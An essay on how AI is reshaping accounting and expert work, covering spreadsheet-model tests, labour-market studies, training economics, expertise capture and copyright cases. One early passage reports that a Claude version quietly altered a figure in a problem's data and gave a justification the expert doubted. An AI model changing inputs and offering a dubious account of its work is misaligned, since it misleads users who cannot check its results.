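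The shortest problem asks for a builder's bid on a wall 20 feet long, 6 feet high and 2 feet thick. Two workers, each paid $10 an hour, need three eight-hour days. Benefits add 20 percent to their wages, lava rock costs $3 a cubic foot, and the builder adds 30 percent to the cost. The rock comes to $720 and the labour to $576, so the bid is $1,684.80. The longest problem, a teaching case about a power company, has 1,420 words and 101 figures and asks for the best of many possible plans. Grossman took half a day to build a good model of it and students can take days, while Claude took a few minutes.

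Claude's two stronger versions built all five models correctly, and the models still gave the right answers after Grossman and Hsu changed some of the figures. The weakest version, since removed from the add-in, sometimes made glaring errors. But in the power company case, the strongest version altered one figure in the data, which changed the sixth digit of the answer. Its stated reason was that the change made the calculation more stable. Grossman, an expert in such calculations, didn't believe this, but a beginner might have.

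Most students who worked alone in Panko's experiments made mistakes, so AI is probably already more reliable than a beginner on problems of this size. But Grossman and Hsu could check Claude's models against correct ones, which an accountant who needs a new model doesn't have.

Real financial models are longer and harder to check. Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) tests how well AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own, build financial models in Excel. On 20 October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the best score, 76.67 percent. Each attempt took about half an hour and cost about $16, which the median American accountant earns in 24 minutes. A firm can now get a draft model cheaply, but it still needs someone who can find the mistakes.

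### Accountants who use AI

Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT studied how accountants use generative AI, which produces text and other content. They surveyed 277 accountants in November 2024 and March 2025. They also analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and medium-sized firms that used one company's AI accounting software.

The economics blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) describes results that look very good for accountants. Those who used AI served 55 percent more clients a week than those who didn't. The heaviest users spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, or about 3.5 hours of a 40-hour week, and more time talking to clients and checking quality. Firms using AI kept more detailed records, sorting transactions into 12 percent more accounts. They also finished each month's accounts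 about two weeks after the month ended, a week sooner than other firms.

The time saved on data entry alone can hardly explain the extra clients. An accountant who spends two hours a week on each of 20 clients works 40 hours. With 55 percent more clients, she would have 31 and work 62 hours. Saving 3.5 hours on data entry would cover only a small part of the extra 22. AI probably saved time on other tasks too, and the AI users also billed more hours. Part of the difference may have existed before firms bought the software, since those with many small, simple clients have the most reason to buy it.

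Choi and Xie (2025) acknowledge in *Human + AI in Accounting*, the public registration of their project, that the firms had chosen to use AI. They planned an experiment in which a coin flip would decide which accountants got it. In a pilot, accountants with AI categorized transactions faster and more accurately than those without it. The gain is therefore probably real, but the survey can't show how large it is.

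Experienced accountants gained the most. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, reports that they stepped in when the software marked its answer as uncertain, while junior staff were more likely to accept it anyway. The experienced accountants also used AI more for simple categorizing and less for accruals, which record income or costs in a different month from the one when the money moves. Accountants used AI mostly for bookkeeping and had hardly begun to use it for audits, tax strategy or valuation. Only about a tenth of those surveyed used it every day, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*.

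### What employers did

Choi and Xie studied people who had accounting jobs, so they couldn't see whether employers were hiring fewer accountants. Daniela De la Parra, John Gallemore and Stephen Glaeser of the University of North Carolina, with Jens Böke of the University of Münster, looked at hiring. According to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *AI and the accounting profession*, they searched more than 76 million job advertisements from 2014 to 2023, placed by about 6,800 public companies, for jobs that combined AI skills with accounting.

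For each such specialist a company hired, it typically advertised about five fewer jobs requiring accounting skills and about two fewer traditional accounting jobs, such as auditor or tax specialist. Companies that invested more in AI for accounting filed their annual reports about five days earlier, and a typical company's audit costs were about $425,000 lower. Quality didn't seem to suffer. These companies were no more likely to have to correct their published accounts, and their tax forecasts were more accurate.

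The study mostly covers machine learning from before generative AI, so it offers little evidence about tools like Claude. It also counts job advertisements, not jobs, and a company may place fewer advertisements because its accountants stay longer or because it has moved its accounting to an outside firm. But neither would easily explain lower audit costs, which suggest that auditors found the accounts easier to check.

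Less than 3 percent of job advertisements in each area of accounting sought people who combined AI and accounting, so the overall effect on jobs was still small. Gallemore expects a larger effect, and imagines a company that once needed 10 or 20 junior accountants keeping two to oversee the process.

At firms that sell accounting services, the number of accountants has hardly grown. CPA Trendlines' *CPAs Not Wanted* compares federal figures for 2021 and 2025:

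| Group | Change in jobs | Change in average pay |
|---|---|---|
| Accountants and auditors | +1.2% | +11.1% |
| Bookkeeping clerks | −3.6% | +17.7% |
| Tax preparers | −8.6% | +19.6% |
| Sales representatives | +77.7% | +21.6% |
| Everyone in the industry | +8.8% | +21.6% |

Prices rose by about 19 percent over those years, so the accountants' average pay fell by 7 percent in real terms, while the clerks' pay nearly kept up. The fall in accountants' pay doesn't suggest a shortage of them, and CPA Trendlines concludes that firms are replacing accountants with salespeople, managers and technology staff.

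That conclusion goes a little too far. The figures cover payroll companies as well as accounting firms, and those companies could have hired many of the new salespeople and software developers. The period also starts before ChatGPT, so AI can't explain all of the change. The weak pay is harder to dismiss, because it continues the pattern Friedman and colleagues found among accounting graduates in the 2010s.

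### The official forecast to 2035

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of bookkeeping clerks would fall by 85,600, or about 6 percent, between 2025 and 2035. It attributes the decline to software and expects the remaining clerks to do more analysis and advising. Employers could cut these jobs without dismissing anyone, because the decline averages about 8,600 jobs a year, while the Bureau expects 144,100 openings a year as clerks retire or change occupations.

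Accountants have a better outlook. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' previous edition projected 5 percent growth, from 1,579,800 jobs in 2024 to 1,652,600 in 2034, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*. In the new edition, *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau projects that the wider group of business and financial occupations will grow by 5.5 percent by 2035, compared with 3.5 percent for all jobs. Australian forecasters also expect accounting and finance jobs to grow faster than the national labour market, according to Umesh (2026) in *Australian accounting workforce set to expand by 2030, research finds*.

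The American projections assume that technology will advance about as fast as it has in the past. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics explains that it departs from this assumption only where there is convincing evidence, and acknowledges that AI could speed up progress. The same approach led it to underestimate how quickly jobs for bank tellers and desktop publishers would disappear.

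The Bureau may be making the same mistake with customer service representatives. It expects their number to fall by 141,800 between 2025 and 2035, but the Daily Herald reports that it fell by 130,180 in the year to May 2025. One year's count can be unreliable, but another loss of that size would account for almost all of the decline the Bureau expects over ten years.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics published a separate ranking of how exposed each occupation is to AI. The ranking, described in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, uses five sources. Three are researchers' estimates of which work AI could help with, and two use records of what people asked Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do. The Bureau ranked 831 occupations by each source, combined the ranks and sorted the occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure.

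The top group has 206 occupations, according to the news site TechInformed. It includes customer service representatives, whose numbers the Bureau expects to fall by 5 percent, and web developers, whose numbers it expects to rise by almost 4 percent. The Bureau warns that exposure is not a forecast of jobs or pay. The ranking is relative, so some occupations would be in the top group even if AI could do very little. The three estimates assume AI no better than that of mid-2023, and none of the sources accounts for the dependence between tasks in a job, which is central to Autor and Thompson's theory.

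The economist Gad Levanon compared two of the AI exposure rankings used by the Bureau with federal job counts. Both rate much professional work as at least as exposed as clerical work, but clerical and sales jobs fell sharply while much professional and managerial work grew faster. In one of the rankings, more exposed occupations tended to have higher job growth, with a modest correlation of 0.28.

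### Young workers, Danish workers and software developers

The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that jobs did decline for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. They used monthly records of more than three million workers from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) gives their main result as a relative decline of about 16 percent in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in these occupations since generative AI became widely available. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs.

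The 16 percent decline is relative to less exposed work. If jobs for young people in less exposed work grew from 100 to 110, exposed work that also started with 100 jobs would have about 92, not 84. Public Accountant's *Why AI loves experienced accountants* (2025) reports that employers cut jobs rather than pay, and that the losses were in work where people mainly use AI to do a task for them. Where AI mostly helped people do the task themselves, jobs for beginners held up and in some areas grew.

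The three economists say they can't be sure AI explains the whole decline. Interest rates rose in 2022, and at about the same time technology companies ended their heavy pandemic hiring. In a study described in the same Brookings essay, Seyed Mahdi Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger used CVs and job advertisements covering 65 million workers at 280,000 firms to compare companies that adopted generative AI with companies that didn't. The adopters cut junior hiring sharply, kept their senior staff and laid off few people. This comparison reduces the doubt but doesn't remove it, because many of the adopters may themselves be technology companies recovering from a hiring boom.

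For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants and software developers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time on average. Their earnings and hours didn't change, and the data rule out an effect larger than about 1 percent. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when AI tools could do far less than they can now.

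Software developers have had these tools longer than most professionals, and AI does much of their work. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, counts 2.5 million developers in the United States in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared. Output per developer grew 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. Total software output grew about 9.3 percent a year.

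If output keeps growing at that rate, the number of developers will fall only if productivity grows by more than 9.3 percent a year. Bessen expects demand to stay strong for some time, though he says it could run out, as it did for cloth. His figures are almost a year old, and AI has improved a great deal since.

### How all of this can be true

A single employer could produce all of these results. Suppose an accounting firm has 100 accountants, 20 of them aged 22 to 25. In a normal year, ten of the younger accountants turn 26, ten older ones leave and the firm hires ten graduates. After adopting AI, the firm lays off nobody but hires only six graduates. It also attracts enough new clients to hire six experienced accountants from rivals.

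| What a researcher might count | Before | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates hired | 10 | 6 |
| Accountants aged 22 to 25 | 20 | 16 |
| All accountants | 100 | 102 |
| Clients per accountant | 10 | 12 |
| Pay of an accountant who was there throughout | $80,000 | $80,000 |

A researcher who compares the staff's pay and hours, as Humlum and Vestergaard did, finds no effect, because the four graduates the firm didn't hire aren't among the staff. Payroll records broken down by age show that the graduates are missing but not why. A count of the whole occupation, like Bessen's, shows an increase. Choi and Xie's survey would correctly show productive accountants with more clients.

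The results can also differ because the researchers studied different years. Danish workers in 2023 mostly used chatbots, while an American accountant in late 2026 can ask an AI agent for a finished model. Finding no effect in 2023 is weak evidence about 2026, and a large effect on graduates in 2025 may have been partly due to interest rates.

The firm in the example hired its six experienced accountants from other firms. If every firm hired fewer graduates and looked elsewhere for experienced people, there would soon be too few experienced accountants for all of them.

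### How does a junior become a senior?

Accounting needs a constant supply of new people even when it is barely growing. The Bureau projected 124,200 openings a year for accountants, of which about 7,300 come from growth. Nearly all the rest come from people retiring or leaving.

The economist Gary Becker pointed out that a firm won't willingly pay to teach workers general skills, because a rival can hire them once they are trained. Firms usually train juniors anyway because juniors earn them money while they learn, as the economist Luis Garicano explains in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*. A law firm can charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's review of contracts. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses the income that paid for the lawyer's training.

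Garicano and Rayo (2025) built a mathematical model of this bargain in *Training in the Age of AI*. The trainee can't afford lessons and can't simply promise to pay later, so she works in exchange for them (Kellogg Insight, 2026). The firm therefore has a reason to teach her slowly.

A simplified version shows how slowly. Suppose a fully trained accountant produces work worth *X* dollars a year, a trainee works without pay for *T* years, and both sides discount future money at a rate *r*. She can leave at any time and earn what her knowledge is worth by then. To keep her, the firm has to teach her fast enough that her output grows at the rate *r* and reaches *X* at the end. Her output then grows exactly as fast as waiting reduces its value, so seen from the start each year of her work is worth the same to the firm. The whole training is worth:

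T × X × e^(−rT)

Here *e* is the constant, about 2.718. Longer training gives the firm more years of her work, but she has to start with less knowledge and produces less each year. The best training length for the firm is 1/*r* years. At a discount rate of 20 percent that is five years, and she starts at 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, of a trained accountant's output.

Firms train novices in exchange for their work, and AI undermines this exchange when it can do what a novice does. A novice's work is then worth nothing until she knows more than the AI, so the firm has to teach her that much at the start and has less knowledge left to exchange for her work. Garicano and Rayo divide the output of a trained graduate by that of a novice who can only just outperform AI. If the ratio is above *e* (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is below *e*, training gets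 shorter, and further advances in AI can end it altogether.

The table uses the 20 percent rate and invented figures for output.

| | Trained accountant's output | Novice who just beats AI | Ratio | Training | Firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $120,000 | – | – | 5 years | $221,000 |
| AI does basic work | $120,000 | $60,000 | 2 | 3.5 years | $208,000 |
| AI does basic work and helps experts | $180,000 | $60,000 | 3 | 5 years | $331,000 |
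| AI does most of the work | $120,000 | $100,000 | 1.2 | 11 months | $91,000 |

In the second row, AI can do everything that a novice worth $60,000 a year does, yet training is only 6 percent less profitable. Most of the drop in profit comes later, as AI approaches the trained accountant's level. In the third row, AI also makes experts more productive, and training is more profitable than before. Rayo describes this as a race between the two effects.

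The median clerk earned $50,670 in 2025 and the median accountant $83,680. If AI could do everything the median clerk does, a trained accountant would need to produce about $138,000 worth of work a year to stay above the threshold. Pay is a poor measure of output, and senior accountants earn more than the median, but the profession isn't obviously safe on this measure.

The simplified version makes training look easier to sustain than it is. A real firm has to pay a trainee enough to live on, so training earns nothing until her work covers her wages. A trainee who starts today must also guess what AI will be able to do when she finishes.

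The July 2026 Brookings essay, by a university professor, is concerned less with who pays for training than with how people learn. It describes two hypothetical junior analysts who hand in equally good memos, one written with AI and one without. The firm sees no difference, but only the analyst who struggled through the work without AI is likely to spot a flawed argument in a senior colleague's draft ten years later. Experts who trained before AI can supervise it well, but they will retire. No single firm can solve the problem by hiring more juniors, because it would bear the cost and its rivals could hire them away.

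Consultants at Boston Consulting Group did about 19 percentage points worse with AI on a task chosen to be too hard for it, because they trusted its confident wrong answers. The experiment used AI from 2023, so newer AI may be able to do that task. Trusting a wrong answer is still a danger, and Grossman and Hsu raise the same concern about business students, who learned to judge spreadsheet models by building many of them.

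One reply is that AI could be the best teacher a junior ever had, since students with a private tutor do much better than those in a class. The Brookings author agrees that this is possible, but sees students asking for answers and thinks a chatbot that refused to give them would lose its users to a competitor. That is one professor's experience with students who choose their own tools. An employer can choose the tools and make juniors attempt a task before they see the AI's version, but it would have to pay for the slower work, which raises Becker's problem again.

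Oliver, in *Is AI Cutting Accounting Jobs?*, argues that firms should hire more juniors and have them review and refine what AI produces, under experienced colleagues. But Choi and Xie found that juniors were most likely to accept an answer the software had marked as doubtful, so they would be starting with a task they do less well than their senior colleagues. The plan might work if a senior goes over each review with them, but that would take up the time of the people firms most want to keep busy.

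Another reply is that accountants lost a lot of junior work to the spreadsheet and learned their profession anyway. Few people would argue that modern auditors are worse for never having cross-added a ledger sheet in pencil, and some of the work AI is taking over probably teaches just as little. Reconciling a client's bank account may teach more, because juniors see what ordinary transactions look like and so learn to spot odd ones. Firms would need to know which tasks juniors learn from, and until now they had little reason to find out, because juniors did all of them.

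The Brookings argument also assumes that firms will still need human experts to check AI in the 2040s. If AI can check its own work by then, firms won't need the seniors they failed to train, but the graduates who never got a start will have lost their careers either way.

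## Who profits when expertise is built into an AI system?

VisiCalc contained almost none of what accountants knew. It could add up a column and work out what future payments were worth today, but the user had to decide what to calculate and type in the formulas. An accountant who built a clever budget model kept it on his own disk, and the program's makers learned nothing from him.

In the 1980s, programmers tried to put experts' knowledge into computers by interviewing specialists and turning the answers into "expert systems" of hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. Brynjolfsson and Li (2024), in *The Economics of Generative AI*, write that these systems helped to diagnose diseases and recommend loans but had little commercial success. One reason is that experts can't put much of what they know into rules. Economists call this tacit knowledge. For example, an experienced accountant may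 notice that a set of books looks wrong before she can explain why.

Engineers can train a machine learning system on many examples of good work without having to write down the rules experts follow. The system picks up patterns that the people who did the work may never have described, which makes examples of experts' work valuable. Companies get them by recording people on the job, hiring experts to write them and copying what experts have published.

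### Copying the best support agents

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied a large company that sells business software to small American firms and answers their questions by online chat, mostly through agents in the Philippines. The company gave many of its agents an AI assistant, most of them between autumn 2020 and early 2021. An outside AI firm had built the assistant by further training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on past chats and on records of whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took. The firm gave extra weight to chats by top performers. During a chat the assistant suggested replies and links to technical documents, which the agent could ignore.

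Only two people trained agents to use the assistant, and they taught small groups, so members of the same team started at different times. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare agents who had the assistant with agents who didn't have it yet, using records of 5,172 agents and 3 million chats. With the assistant, agents solved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 percent, while the most skilled fifth solved no more than before and their customers were slightly less satisfied.

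After two months, new agents with the assistant solved 2.5 problems an hour, a level that other agents took eight to ten months to reach. When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it for three months still finished chats faster than before they got it, so they had probably learned from its suggestions.

The gain probably came from the assistant passing on the top agents' habits, such as asking more questions before offering a solution. After the rollout, weaker agents' messages became more like those of the best agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. The links to documents probably helped beginners too, so the top agents' examples may not account for the whole gain. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found signs that AI can disrupt the work of top agents.

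Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of a typical agent's pay. The bonuses rewarded agents for handling chats quickly and solving problems, not for producing the examples the assistant learned from. Beginners may have earned more with the assistant, but companies commonly raise the targets when too many agents reach them. For example, a top agent might solve 2.8 problems an hour with or without the assistant, when the target is 2.5. If beginners reach 2.5 and the company raises the target to 3, she loses her bonus because of a tool that learned from her chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no pay records, so they couldn't check whether anything like this happened. They roughly estimated that the company could answer the same number of questions with 12 percent fewer hours of work.

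### What stays when the worker leaves

An employer can collect its workers' judgment without setting out to train a model. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, give the example of a support worker who rejects an AI assistant's reply and writes one that makes an exception for a customer in hardship. The software logs both replies. A quality team approves the worker's reply as a model answer, which the assistant can look up in similar cases. Engineers can then use the two replies to tune the assistant towards the worker's, and build the tuned part into its successor.

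Before the model is tuned on a worker's correction, the company can find that correction and could delete it or give her a copy. After the tuning, it remains only as a tiny change in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, mixed with everybody else's corrections. If she leaves, she still knows how to handle hardship cases, but she loses the prompts, examples and notes she has built up in the assistant, while the company goes on using them. People who changed jobs used to take their methods with them, in their heads or in a notebook.

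Meta set out to collect this kind of material in 2026. It installed software on its American employees' computers that recorded mouse movements, keystrokes and occasional screenshots, to train AI agents to use computers as people do, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a future in which agents "primarily do the work". The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* reports that more than 1,500 people signed a petition and that Meta agreed to let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Meta later suspended the program because other employees may have been able to see some of the data, according to DIGIT.

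### Expertise by the hour

AI companies also buy expertise openly, usually through firms that recruit professionals as contractors. One of the biggest is Mercor, a San Francisco company that opened in 2023. It pays about 30,000 people, including lawyers, doctors and financial consultants, to train AI models, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Investors valued Mercor at $10 billion and its competitor Surge AI at $25 billion.

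The contractors write questions and reference answers, and grade AI models' answers. The Information describes a project for OpenAI in which at least 300 people earned $100 an hour answering questions that took about two hours each. One question asked for the best way to test thousands of genetic variants linked to a disease for less than $50,000.

On 5 December 2026 the median advertised rate for AI training work was $50 an hour, according to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026). The median accountant earns about $40 an hour, but is an employee, often with health insurance and paid holidays. Rates for similar work vary widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found platforms offering US residents from $24 to $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance. In October, recruiters advertised $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, according to PYMNTS's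 *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). These advertised rates don't show how many hours anyone worked at them.

According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, Mercor's experts receive 60 to 70 percent of what its customers pay, and they earn more than $85 an hour on average and over $2 million a day in total. An AI company therefore pays between $121 and $142 for an hour of work that earns the expert $85. At $85 an hour, $2 million a day pays for about 23,500 hours of work, or 47 minutes for each of the 30,000 people, so for most of them this must be a sideline. Because the pay is hourly, an expert earns the same however many people use the model her answers help to improve.

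Experts who sell their knowledge for use in AI systems may be helping to make it cheap. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses the term "Codifier's Curse" for a trap in which each expert has good reason to take the money, though experts as a group would be better off refusing.

Suppose a field has 100 specialists, and each will lose $50,000 of future income if an AI company builds their skill into its system. The company needs examples from any ten of them and offers $20,000 each. A specialist who refuses still loses the $50,000 if ten others accept, so she is better off accepting. The ten who sell collect $200,000 in total, while all 100 specialists together lose $5 million in future income. Much of that $5 million goes to clients, who pay less for the same work, so it isn't all a loss to society. The specialists could prevent this only by refusing together, which is hard to organize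 when the company can recruit anywhere in the world.

### Headnotes and pirated books

A lot of expertise is already in print, and AI companies have often copied it without paying. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, on 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first US appeals court to rule on whether training an AI can be fair use, the rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission.

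The case concerned Westlaw, a database of court decisions that lawyers pay to search. Its owner, Thomson Reuters, employs editors who write headnotes, short statements of each point of law in a decision. ROSS Intelligence, founded by three computer science students, wanted to build a rival search engine that would answer questions in plain English. Thomson Reuters says it refused ROSS a licence, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*.

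ROSS then hired another company, LegalEase, to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo had a legal question and several passages from court decisions, each labeled from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers took thousands of the questions from headnotes, and the "great" passages were mostly the ones that Westlaw had linked to the same headnote. So ROSS's program learned how Westlaw's editors phrased points of law and which lines of a decision they thought supported them.

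In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote for the court that headnotes are original enough for copyright. She held that ROSS's use of them wasn't fair because ROSS had a very similar purpose to Westlaw's and aimed to compete directly with it.

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied "merger", the doctrine that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to state an idea. The objection has some force because Thomson Reuters told its editors to generally follow the language of the judicial opinions, which nobody owns. But the decision covers only 2,243 headnotes, which the trial judge picked because they closely matched a question in the memos and clearly differed from the text of the opinions.

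According to the Third Circuit (2026) transcript, ROSS's lawyer told the judges that the case threatened "the core technology of the AI revolution". It may not, because ROSS's program only found passages in existing decisions and never wrote anything new, so a court could treat a language model differently.

The ruling protects Thomson Reuters, which owns the copyright in the headnotes, rather than the editors whose judgment ROSS copied. The company has used the headnotes to train its own AI search tool.

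Book authors have received money directly. In July 2026 a federal judge approved a settlement in which Anthropic pays $1.5 billion for using pirated books, or about $3,000 a book, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Authors and publishers had claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 works on the settlement's list. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) explains that the whole fund, less lawyers' fees and expenses, goes to those who claimed. That is about $3,400 per claimed work before the deductions.

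Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement pays for pirating books, not for training on them. Judge William Alsup, who first had the case, ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use but building a library from pirated copies was not. By that reasoning, an AI company that buys an accounting textbook owes its author nothing more for training on it. Under *Baker v. Selden*, copyright also doesn't cover the accounting methods the book explains. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* points out that because Anthropic settled, the case sets no precedent for other AI companies.

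### Where the revenue goes

Anthropic took in $1.5 billion about every eight days in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue for the second quarter of 2025 was $787 million, according to Fortune (2026). The table compares its results with those of its main rival, OpenAI, using figures from Sacra and The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*.

| | Revenue | Operating result |
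|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | small profit |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion loss |
| OpenAI, second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $12.3 billion loss |

For every $100 that customers paid Anthropic in the third quarter, it spent about $103, much of it on computing. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX, one of its suppliers, $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower payments in May and June, according to the newsletter Analytics Drift. If Anthropic paid the full rate from July, SpaceX alone received $22 of every $100 that customers paid.

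Chip designers earn money whether or not AI companies make a profit. Nvidia, whose chips run most large AI models, reported a net profit of $72.9 billion on revenue of $130.5 billion for the year to January 2025. Its chips are a complementary asset in Teece's sense, since anyone who wants to profit from an AI model needs them. But AI companies have bought the chips partly with investors' money, so Nvidia's profits could fall quickly if investors stopped funding those companies.

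The people behind Anthropic can gain even in a quarter with an operating loss. Staff with shares gain if investors think the company is worth more, and part of the spending goes into future models. Anthropic also reports an adjusted profit of 15 percent of revenue, or about $2.5 billion, before counting pay in shares and about $2 billion for matching donations.

Competition limits what AI companies can charge. Some developers, such as DeepSeek and Mistral, have published the weights (trained parameters) of some of their models, so anyone with suitable computers can run those models. A company that keeps its model private can charge more than the cost of running an open one only if its model does the job better.

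Suppose an open AI model can draft a financial model for $4, but an accountant needs ten minutes longer to correct its draft than a private model's. At $40 an hour, those ten minutes cost $6.67, so the private model's draft is worth at most $10.67. If a lawyer at $400 an hour corrects it instead, the ten minutes cost $66.67, and the draft is worth at most $70.67. An AI company can therefore charge most where it saves the time of the best-paid experts. When open models' drafts take no longer to correct, the price falls towards $4 for everyone.

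Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 2 percent of the value they create. An AI company may keep more if its customers find it hard to leave. An accounting firm whose staff have spent two years correcting one company's assistant may not be able to transfer those corrections to a competitor's, much as users of Lotus 1-2-3 had macros that ran only in Lotus.

### Employers, clients and the experts who remain

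Employers gain the hours that AI saves, but how long they keep the gain depends on where the AI's knowledge came from. An AI company that buys examples from accountants sells the resulting model to every accounting firm, so competition should push the firms to pass the saving on to clients. An assistant that has learned from one firm's own staff is harder for rivals to match, so that firm can keep charging the old price for longer. This gives it a strong reason to record what its best people do.

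Clients gain most when AI gives them something they would never have paid an expert for. A shop owner who couldn't afford an accountant can now get a working budget model from Claude for the price of a subscription. But if she doesn't know enough to spot a wrong assumption in it, she gains less than she thinks.

Established experts may do well for a time. If AI does the work that used to pay for beginners' training, fewer people will learn the trade, and those who already know it will become scarce.

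Suppose a field has 100 experts, and each year five retire and only three beginners qualify. After ten years there are 80. With an elasticity of demand of 2, their fees would have to rise by about 12 percent to bring demand down to what 80 people can do. With an elasticity of 0.5, they would have to rise by 56 percent. The calculation assumes that AI can't do the experts' own work. If it learns that work too, from examples that some of them sold, their fees will fall instead.

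### Paying people for what the machine learned

When the customer support study came out, a Wired reporter asked whether the top workers whose chats had trained the bot should be compensated, according to MIT News. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think companies may need to pay people for contributing training data, because later versions of the assistant will have less to learn from if the best agents stop working out new solutions. Those agents increasingly accepted the assistant's suggestions, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats.

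Payments to the best agents needn't be large. Suppose a company employs 1,000 agents at $10,000 a year each, and an assistant saves 12 percent of their hours, worth $1.2 million a year. Giving a tenth of that to the 200 best agents would add $600, or 6 percent, to each one's yearly pay.

Employers can reply that they already pay for the work that produced the examples. Ekelhart and colleagues partly agree. A worker develops her judgment with help from colleagues, clients and tools that the company provides, so she can't reasonably claim all of the result.

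It is also hard to measure what each person contributed. If 200 agents all know how to fix a login problem, the assistant would be just as good if any one of them were left out. A company that paid each agent for the difference she made would therefore pay nobody, even though all the assistant's training on logins came from these agents. They could bargain for a share only as a group. And if a company paid for each example it used, agents might start writing chats to suit the training system instead of the customer.

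Ekelhart and colleagues propose three changes to the software that would make it easier to carry out whatever deal a worker and her employer reach. The system would record who contributed each item when it stores it. It would keep the worker's general methods separate from confidential client information, so that somebody could extract the methods. There would also be a set procedure for what she takes with her when she leaves. These changes can't recover what has already gone into a model's parameters, so the system would have to start keeping records before a dispute arises.

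Licensing makes more sense for published work, because copyright already identifies an owner. Thomson Reuters argued in court that ROSS had harmed an emerging market in licences for AI training. But licence fees go to whoever owns the copyright, and Westlaw's editors don't own the headnotes they write. An owner can also refuse to license a competitor, as Thomson Reuters did. Large payments could protect the biggest AI companies, since $1.5 billion is about a week's revenue for Anthropic but would ruin almost any start-up. Requiring licences for everything would make AI companies find and pay the owners of millions of works, each worth very little to the companies.

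Profit sharing would avoid having to value each contribution, but there may be no profit to share. If Anthropic had promised 5 percent of its operating profit to 30,000 experts, they would have received nothing for the third quarter of 2026. If the contract had used adjusted profit instead, they would have received about $4,200 each. The experts would therefore have to negotiate over accounting definitions with a company that understands those definitions far better than they do.

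Profit sharing also reaches only people with a contract, and many contributors never had one. Translators whose sentences went into translation memories can't show which of those sentences ended up in a training set. A tax on AI companies, or on what their customers save by using AI, could raise money for these people, but the government would have to pay it to the public in general, because nobody could tell contributors from everyone else.

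## Where does the comparison with the spreadsheet break down?

AI may well change professional work in much the way the spreadsheet changed accounting. Both make some of the tasks in a job cheap, leave the rest to people, and lead customers to ask for work they couldn't afford before. In 1979 anyone could have listed the tasks accountants were about to lose, but few would have guessed that a property investor would build a model of his own lease.

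The history of new jobs also supports the argument. Autor and Thompson point out in *Beyond Job Displacement* that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 did a kind of job that did not exist in 1940. US statisticians did not recognize "web designer" as an occupation before 1990, or "data scientist" before 2018. Forecasters can see the work a new machine will take over but not the work people will think of later, so a list of threatened tasks looks gloomier than it should.

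Yu and Li (2026), in *From Clerks to Agentic AI*, divide the recent history of automation in finance into computers and spreadsheets from 1985, rule-based index funds from 2000 and AI from 2015. Revenue per employee rose from each period to the next, even after inflation. They also counted how often five large American institutions, including JPMorgan Chase, mentioned AI and automation in their annual reports. When a firm wrote more about AI, it managed more money per employee, but its labour cost per employee hardly changed. Yu and Li conclude that firms reorganize work long before they cut costs.

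This evidence is weak, because it covers only five firms and a firm can write about AI without using it. Labour cost per employee also doesn't measure job losses, since a bank that dismissed half its staff and paid the rest the same would show no change.

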